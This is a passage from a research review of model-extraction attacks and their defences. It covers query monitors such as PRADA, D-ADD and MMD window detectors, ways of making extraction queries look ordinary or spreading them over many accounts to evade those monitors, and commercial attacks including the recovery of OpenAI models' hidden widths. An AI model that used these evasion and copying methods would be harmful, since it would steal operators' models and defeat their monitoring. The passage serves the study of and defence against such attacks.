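*PRADA* works poorly against an attacker who sends public photographs, because the distances between photographs look much the same whoever sends them. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, instead compare an account's last 16 or 32 queries with the target's training data. The comparison uses features, the numbers that the target computes just before its final layer. For each class, the monitor stores the average and spread of the training images' features and measures how far the account's queries are from them. With a single feature, the distance is

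d = (μ_train − μ_account)² + (σ_train − σ_account)²

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. Suppose the training images of cats have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. An account that sends cats with an average of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9 gets a distance of 0.1. One that sends other animals which the target labels "cat", with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, gets 2.5. A single image with a value of 2.8 could easily have come from either account, so the monitor needs several.

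The table shows the percentage of attack queries that each monitor missed when its threshold let 95% of honest queries through. Confidence is the target's highest class probability, and a low value counts as suspicious. A monitor that flagged queries at random would miss 95% of attack queries.

| Target | Honest queries | Attack queries | Confidence | *PRADA* | *D-ADD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
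| MNIST digits | MNIST | Clothing | 5.3 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| MNIST digits | Postal digits | Clothing | 56.8 | 100.0 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5 | 95.5 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.8 | 49.2 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1 | 70.2 | 4.8 |
| Flower species | Flowers | Indoor scenes | 51.2 | 17.7 | 0.0 |

The first two rows come closest to testing Oh and colleagues' remark, since their images are plainly not digits. Checking confidence alone caught nearly all of these images when honest users sent MNIST digits, but missed more than half when honest users sent digits from another collection. Strange images are therefore harder to detect when honest traffic is more varied, and most studies test monitors with honest users whose images come from the target's own dataset.

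When *D-ADD* flags a query, it returns a random label. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of a copy trained on the target's answers to CIFAR-100 photographs from 87.1% to 12.4%, close to guessing, while the target's accuracy on its own test images stayed at 94.3%. Mei and colleagues also tried attackers who mixed 5,000 images from the target's own distribution into their queries. Their copy was 27.5% accurate, whereas a copy trained only on the 5,000 images reached 70.5%. Mei and colleagues count this as a success for the monitor, because the extra photographs made the copy worse. The operator still has a problem, because an attacker who sends only the 5,000 images gets the 70.5% copy with queries that look just like an honest customer's.

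*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a successor to *PRADA*, studied attacks that query a target with natural photographs. A monitor could detect these attacks when the photographs came from a different distribution than the target's training data, but an attacker with enough unlabelled images from the same distribution was "virtually undetectable".

### Drift across a sequence

*DiMEx* searches a diffusion model for informative pictures, and each of its queries looks realistic on its own. Thesia and Suthar published the attack with a two-part defence. One part compares the target's label for each image with the labels from several small models, each trained on part of the target's data. These models tend to disagree on pictures near a decision boundary. The photographs that worked best in *FBI* were also ones on which models disagreed, so this check might flag them too, along with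 difficult photographs from honest users.

The other half tests for steady movement. The step between consecutive queries is vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, where hₜ is the target's features for query t. The monitor averages the cosine of the angle between consecutive steps, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. An optimiser that improves its images gradually should produce positive values.

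| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Attack success | Loss of accuracy for honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – |
| *PRADA* | 61.2% | 2.1% |
| Small models only | 55.4% | 0.8% |
| Drift only | 41.2% | 0.5% |
| Both | 21.6% | 1.4% |

The combined defence cut attack success to 21.6% and added about two milliseconds per query. However, Thesia and Suthar don't define attack success or report a false-alarm rate, which makes the result hard to compare with the others. For the drift test, they expect the cosine between consecutive steps to average near zero for honest users, whose queries are independent. It should average about −½, because consecutive steps share an image that enters one step with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. That would only widen the gap between honest users and a steadily moving attacker. But *DiMEx* also sends batches of random variations on each picture it selects,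 and the average within a batch should also be about −½, so it isn't clear what the drift test detected.

### What it costs to look ordinary

The studies of images test fixed attacks. None of them makes the queries gradually more ordinary while recording both how often the monitor notices and how good the copy is. The best measurement of that kind comes from text, in Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. Their monitor ignores accounts and looks at windows of 1,500 queries, which may come from many users. It turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the window X with past honest traffic Y using the maximum mean discrepancy:

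MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

The function k measures how similar two queries are. If the average similarity is 0.5 within honest traffic, 0.7 within attack traffic and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.4. When a share ρ of the window comes from the attacker, the expected value is multiplied by ρ². At a 5% share it would be 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.001, which is hard to distinguish from the random differences between two honest windows.

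Across fourteen combinations of attack and honest traffic, the monitor flagged 0.3% of honest windows and every window that contained only attack queries. It flagged 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the queries came from the attacker, and 59.0% of those in which 5% did. Larger windows reduce random variation, and on five of the combinations, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with 100 queries per window to 74.4% with 1,500.

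Liu, Guo and Dong then constrained the attacker's queries to resemble normal traffic. The target in this test was a text classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

| Queries | Detection at a 5% share | Detection at 10% or more | Copy's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Constrained, first version | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
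| Constrained, second version | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

The first version lowered detection by 14 percentage points and the copy's accuracy by 9. Guessing between two classes would be right about half the time, so the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. The monitor still caught most windows. The second version lowered accuracy just as much but reduced detection less, so the trade-off between accuracy and concealment isn't fixed. The drop in detection is also uncertain. The main experiments used 50 mixed windows per setting and random seed, and at that sample size a fall from 84% to 70% is a difference of seven windows.

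Studies of language models also suggest that how an attacker obtains queries affects how easily they are detected. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two monitors detected an attack that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups, but mostly could not distinguish ordinary use from an attack that took its questions from existing collections. In the testbed used in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), campaigns that went undetected achieved at most 42% of the capability gain of a detectable campaign.

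A probe can look ordinary without losing information. The membership queries of Wen and colleagues worked best when they stayed so close to the original photograph that a person would hardly notice the change. Larger changes would have made them stranger and less useful. None of these studies tested whether kennen-io's images could be made to look more ordinary with little loss of information.

### When most alarms are false

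Attackers are rare among customers, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service has 100,000 honest accounts and 50 that send probes, and its monitor catches all 50 with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also flags 1,000 honest accounts. The share of flags that are correct is

50 / (50 + 1,000) ≈ 4.8%

so more than 95 of every 100 flagged customers have done nothing wrong. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.05%. With a rate of 17%, like *FlowGuard*'s for single photographs, there would be 17,000 false flags and only 0.3% of all flags would be correct.

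Experiments of the usual size can't show that a monitor meets such a standard. Juuti and colleagues report no false alarms on their digit classifier, but they simulated only fifteen honest clients for it. A monitor that flags 18% of honest clients would flag none of the fifteen about one time in twenty. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per window or per account. If a service tests an honest account in 20 independent windows, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it has about an 18% chance of flagging that account at least once.

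This limits what an operator can reasonably do with a flag. Returning random labels to flagged accounts, as *D-ADD* does, would ruin the service for 1,000 paying customers in the example. A second check on the flagged accounts is more practical. If it cleared 95% of those customers and kept 45 of the 50 attackers, 95 flags would remain, nearly half of them correct. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and a customer with an unusual camera might fail both.

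### A handful of probes and thousands of queries

Monitors that gather evidence over time are better suited to detecting model copying than property inference. Copying a model usually takes thousands of queries or more, whereas kennen-i needed only twelve images to infer all its target properties, and *FBI* needed at most five photographs to identify a known model.

*PRADA* doesn't test an account until it has recorded more than 100 distances. *D-ADD* fills each new account's window with training images so that honest customers get correct answers from the start. As a result, the first few queries have little influence on the score. Twelve probes make up 0.8% of a window of 1,500 queries. The expected MMD² scales with the square of this share, ρ², so it is about 1/16,000 of its value for a window of probes alone.

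Learned images may well be a disadvantage against the remaining monitors, which score each image separately. *FlowGuard* flagged 17% of photographs and 96.5% of *MAZE* pictures. Suppose a monitor flags honest users' images and probes at these rates. An honest user who sends twelve images has an 89% chance of at least one flag, so one flag doesn't show that a user is probing. But the monitor would flag about two of the honest user's images on average, and eleven or twelve of twelve probes. If the flags were independent, an honest user would get ten or more about once in a million times. Counting flags could therefore expose a short series of strange images, provided that few honest users send consistently unusual images. But kennen-i needed only a single probe to detect max-pooling. That probe could produce at most one flag, and the monitor would also flag 17% of honest images.

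These figures use the detection rate for generated CIFAR-10 pictures, but learned probes might be easier or harder to detect. The outsider could defeat the count by sending natural photographs instead, but would then need more informative answers or more queries.

### Returning less in each answer

An operator can also make each answer less useful, which works from the first query and doesn't require deciding which users are honest. In the digit experiments, returning only the top label protected the networks well against probes that used natural images, but less well against those that used learned images.

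The protection against copying weakens as the attacker sends more queries. The table gives the percentage agreement that Thesia and Suthar report for copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The copies were trained on the classifier's answers to public photographs.

| Queries | Probabilities | Top label only |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.2 | 35.4 |
| 10,000 | 62.1 | 55.2 |
| 100,000 | 83.5 | 79.2 |

The attacker lost between 4 and 7 points when the service returned only labels, far less than it gained from making ten times as many queries. Juuti and colleagues found almost no effect on agreement in their attacks. Probabilities did help their copies produce adversarial images that also fooled the target, so hiding probabilities may hinder a follow-up attack more than the copying. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reports that its attack also weakened when the service returned less than the full list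 of probabilities.

Returning only a label also makes the classifier less useful to ordinary users. A customer who receives only "cat" can't distinguish a prediction made with a probability of 0.99 from one made with 0.51. Someone who sends every prediction below 0.8 to a person for checking would have to send all of them or none. Rankings would preserve the second choice, but they revealed nearly as much about the digit networks as probabilities did. An operator could return probabilities only to customers it has vetted, or round them coarsely while still letting customers apply a threshold such as 0.8. These experiments also didn't measure how much a learned probe would still reveal through rounded probabilities.

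## Evidence from commercial systems

Researchers had trained or downloaded nearly all the targets described so far, which let them check their inferences. An outsider probing a commercial service has to pay for each query, doesn't know what software surrounds the classifier, and can usually get the true answer only from the operator.

### Exact copies for a few cents

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, which trained models on their customers' data. Amazon's models were logistic regressions, which for two classes compute the probability

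p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

where w is a list of d weights and β is a constant. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal w·x + β, so every answer gives a linear equation, and d + 1 random queries are normally enough to solve for all the unknowns. Suppose a model with one input returns 0.50 at x = 1 and 0.88 at x = 2. The log-odds are 0 and 2, so w is 2 and β is −2.

| Service | Data | Queries | Cost |
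|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Circles (artificial points) | 278 | $0.03 |
| Amazon | Iris flowers | 644 | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Handwritten digits | 650 | $0.07 |
| Amazon | Census records | 1,485 | $0.15 |
| BigML | Credit risk | 1,150 | Depends on the model owner's fee |

Every copy agreed with its target on 100% of the inputs tested. The digit classifier sorted 64-pixel images into ten classes, and copying it took 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 queries. Optimised images would have added little, because almost any image yields a usable equation when the service returns precise probabilities. In tests where the target returned only labels, the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. At Amazon's price, 100 times 650 queries, or 65,000, would have cost $6.50.

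Tramèr and colleagues also inferred some hidden properties of Amazon's service without using shadow models or gradients. The documentation didn't fully explain how Amazon prepared its data, so they tried the attack under different assumptions and kept those that produced a matching copy. The results indicated that Amazon fitted one joint model for all classes, while BigML fitted a separate yes/no model for each. They also recovered the boundaries of the ranges Amazon sorted numerical values into, and these boundaries reveal how the training data are distributed.

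The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. They knew the training data, but Amazon didn't let customers download the weights, so the researchers could check a copy only by comparing its outputs with the service's.

### Optimised images against vision services

In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested gradient-designed images on services from five companies. They used a pre-trained network's gradients to alter photographs so that the images would lie near the target service's decision boundaries, then trained the network on the service's answers.

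The researchers trained the Microsoft, Google and IBM targets by uploading public datasets, but Clarifai's filter for offensive pictures and Face++'s emotion recogniser were existing products. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, obtained with the researchers' own method for altering the photographs at the largest budget reported for each target.

| Target | Queries | Cost | Target | Copy, random photographs | Copy, optimised images |
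|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 76.1 |
| Microsoft, flowers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.7 | 79.2 | 88.1 |
| Clarifai, offensive pictures | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.1 | 76.1 | 91.6 |
| Face++, emotions | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.1 | 58.1 | 70.8 |
| Google, flowers | 2,550 | – | 89.2 | 60.1 | 88.1 |
| IBM, faces | 3,320 | – | 84.9 | – | 83.7 |

Optimisation raised accuracy by 6 to 28 points, far more than the gain of about one point that Oliynyk and colleagues found with public photographs of the right classes. One possible reason is that these services returned confidence values, while the targets of Oliynyk and colleagues returned only labels. The gain also depended on how the researchers altered the photographs. A standard gradient attack gained only 2 to 4 points over random photographs on the first four targets. The methods that gained more could control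 how confidently the copy misclassified the altered image. Yu and colleagues think this control kept the images close to the boundary.

However, the size of the gain is uncertain. The Microsoft and Google flower classifiers were trained on the same dataset and had similar accuracy. The researchers also used the same copy architecture and number of queries for both. Yet random photographs gave 79.2% on one and 60.1% on the other, a difference the paper doesn't explain.

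The paper reports the copies' accuracy but not their agreement with the targets. For Face++, accuracies of 72.1% and 70.8% are compatible with any agreement from 43% to 99%. Face++ had no official test set, so the researchers assembled one of 1,010 images.

The *CloudLeak* experiment shows that altered images can remain useful after passing through a real service. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems. For example, a service might shrink or compress an uploaded picture and destroy a fine pattern in it. The *CloudLeak* images were altered photographs, however, and nobody in these studies sent a commercial service images like kennen-io's.

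Saving money was not a strong reason to optimise the probe images. A thousand queries cost between $0.50 and $3, so an attacker could have sent several thousand more random images for a few dollars.

Yu and colleagues reported their findings to all five companies. Face++ replied and encouraged them to test its other services.

### The hidden width of production language models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered exact internal facts about OpenAI's commercial language models. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Its last layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of h hidden values. The number h, called the hidden width, often correlates with the model's total size, and companies usually keep it secret.

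An outsider can work out h from the scores because the scores can't vary independently. Suppose a model has two hidden values, a and b, and a vocabulary of three tokens with scores a, b and a + b. From the score lists (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, −1, 4), an outsider can work out that the third score is always the sum of the other two, so there are only two independent values. With a real model, the outsider collects more than h lists and counts how many are independent. The same lists also determine the last layer's weights, up to an unknown h × h matrix.

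OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues could combine these two features to reconstruct the log-probabilities for every token. They chose each query's settings carefully, but the prompts could be random and they used no gradients.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Queries to find the width | Cost | Cost to recover the last layer |
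|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the attack and confirmed all five widths, which makes the result unusually reliable for a commercial system. However, its involvement also affected what the public learned. The researchers tested only models they had advance permission to test, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths. They recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

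OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, the paper proposes forbidding customers from adjusting scores and viewing log-probabilities in the same query, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) has since shown that the outputs can also reveal a narrow layer directly beneath the last one.

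The method works only when a model has more outputs than hidden values. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 hidden values returns ten scores, so an outsider can't count more than ten hidden values. With 1,000 classes, an outsider could in principle count all 512 if the service returned precise probabilities for every class.

### Copying campaigns that operators report

In February 2026, Anthropic and Google both described campaigns to copy their language models. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges and attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese company MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Google's model Gemini output its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google says its systems recognised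 the campaign in real time. It attributes extraction attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and says it had seen no direct attacks on its models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

The queries in these reports were ordinary text. In Google's example, the attackers instructed Gemini to reason in the user's language. Anthropic quotes a typical prompt, a request for expert data analysis. It would look harmless from one customer, but it stood out because tens of thousands of variations arrived through hundreds of coordinated accounts. People wrote the prompts to elicit valuable skills such as coding and reasoning, but neither company describes inputs optimised by gradient descent. Attackers may not need such inputs, since a language model's long answer to a plain question is already good training material, while an image classifier returns at most a list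 of numbers.

The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report made fewer than 700 exchanges each on average. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) cite the report as evidence of copying through many accounts. They argue that this method can evade monitors that examine each account separately.

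Outsiders can't verify most of this. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but it hasn't published the underlying data. Neither company measured how much the copied answers improved anyone's model. Their reports can include only campaigns they noticed and chose to disclose. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. People also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. Anthropic calls training one model on another's outputs a widely used and legitimate method, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

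### Whether real attackers compute gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers of machine-learning systems use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against more elaborate attacks. They present three real-world case studies and ask researchers to take an attacker's costs into account. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients to craft inputs.

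Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, also conclude that such attacks are unlikely in most business settings. They think thieves are unlikely to target a model trained only on public data, because stealing it would give them no competitive advantage.

In most of the evidence from commercial systems, attackers did not rely on optimised inputs. Random inputs were enough to copy Amazon's models, random prompts were enough to find the width of OpenAI's, and the reported campaigns used plain text. *CloudLeak* is the exception because it used optimised images, but its attackers were researchers.

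However, a lack of reports is weak evidence that small-scale probing does not happen. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. Successful evasion can lead to a break-in, which gives the victim a reason to investigate. Inferring a classifier's architecture from a dozen images causes no immediate damage, and monitors that look for patterns over many queries would probably miss it.

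Suppose n outsiders probe commercial services, and each has an independent probability q of being noticed and publicly reported. The probability that no report appears is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q, the chance that a campaign is reported, is 5% for large copying campaigns and 0.1% for campaigns that use a dozen images. These values are invented, but under them 100 large campaigns would produce no reports only 0.6% of the time, while 100 small ones would produce none 90% of the time. The absence of reports is therefore much stronger evidence against large campaigns than against small ones. It doesn't show that anyone is probing in secret, since there would also be no reports if nobody had tried.

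Attackers can also design inputs without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best one. Choosing the photographs in *FBI* required no gradients either. Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients therefore doesn't show that they send only ordinary inputs.
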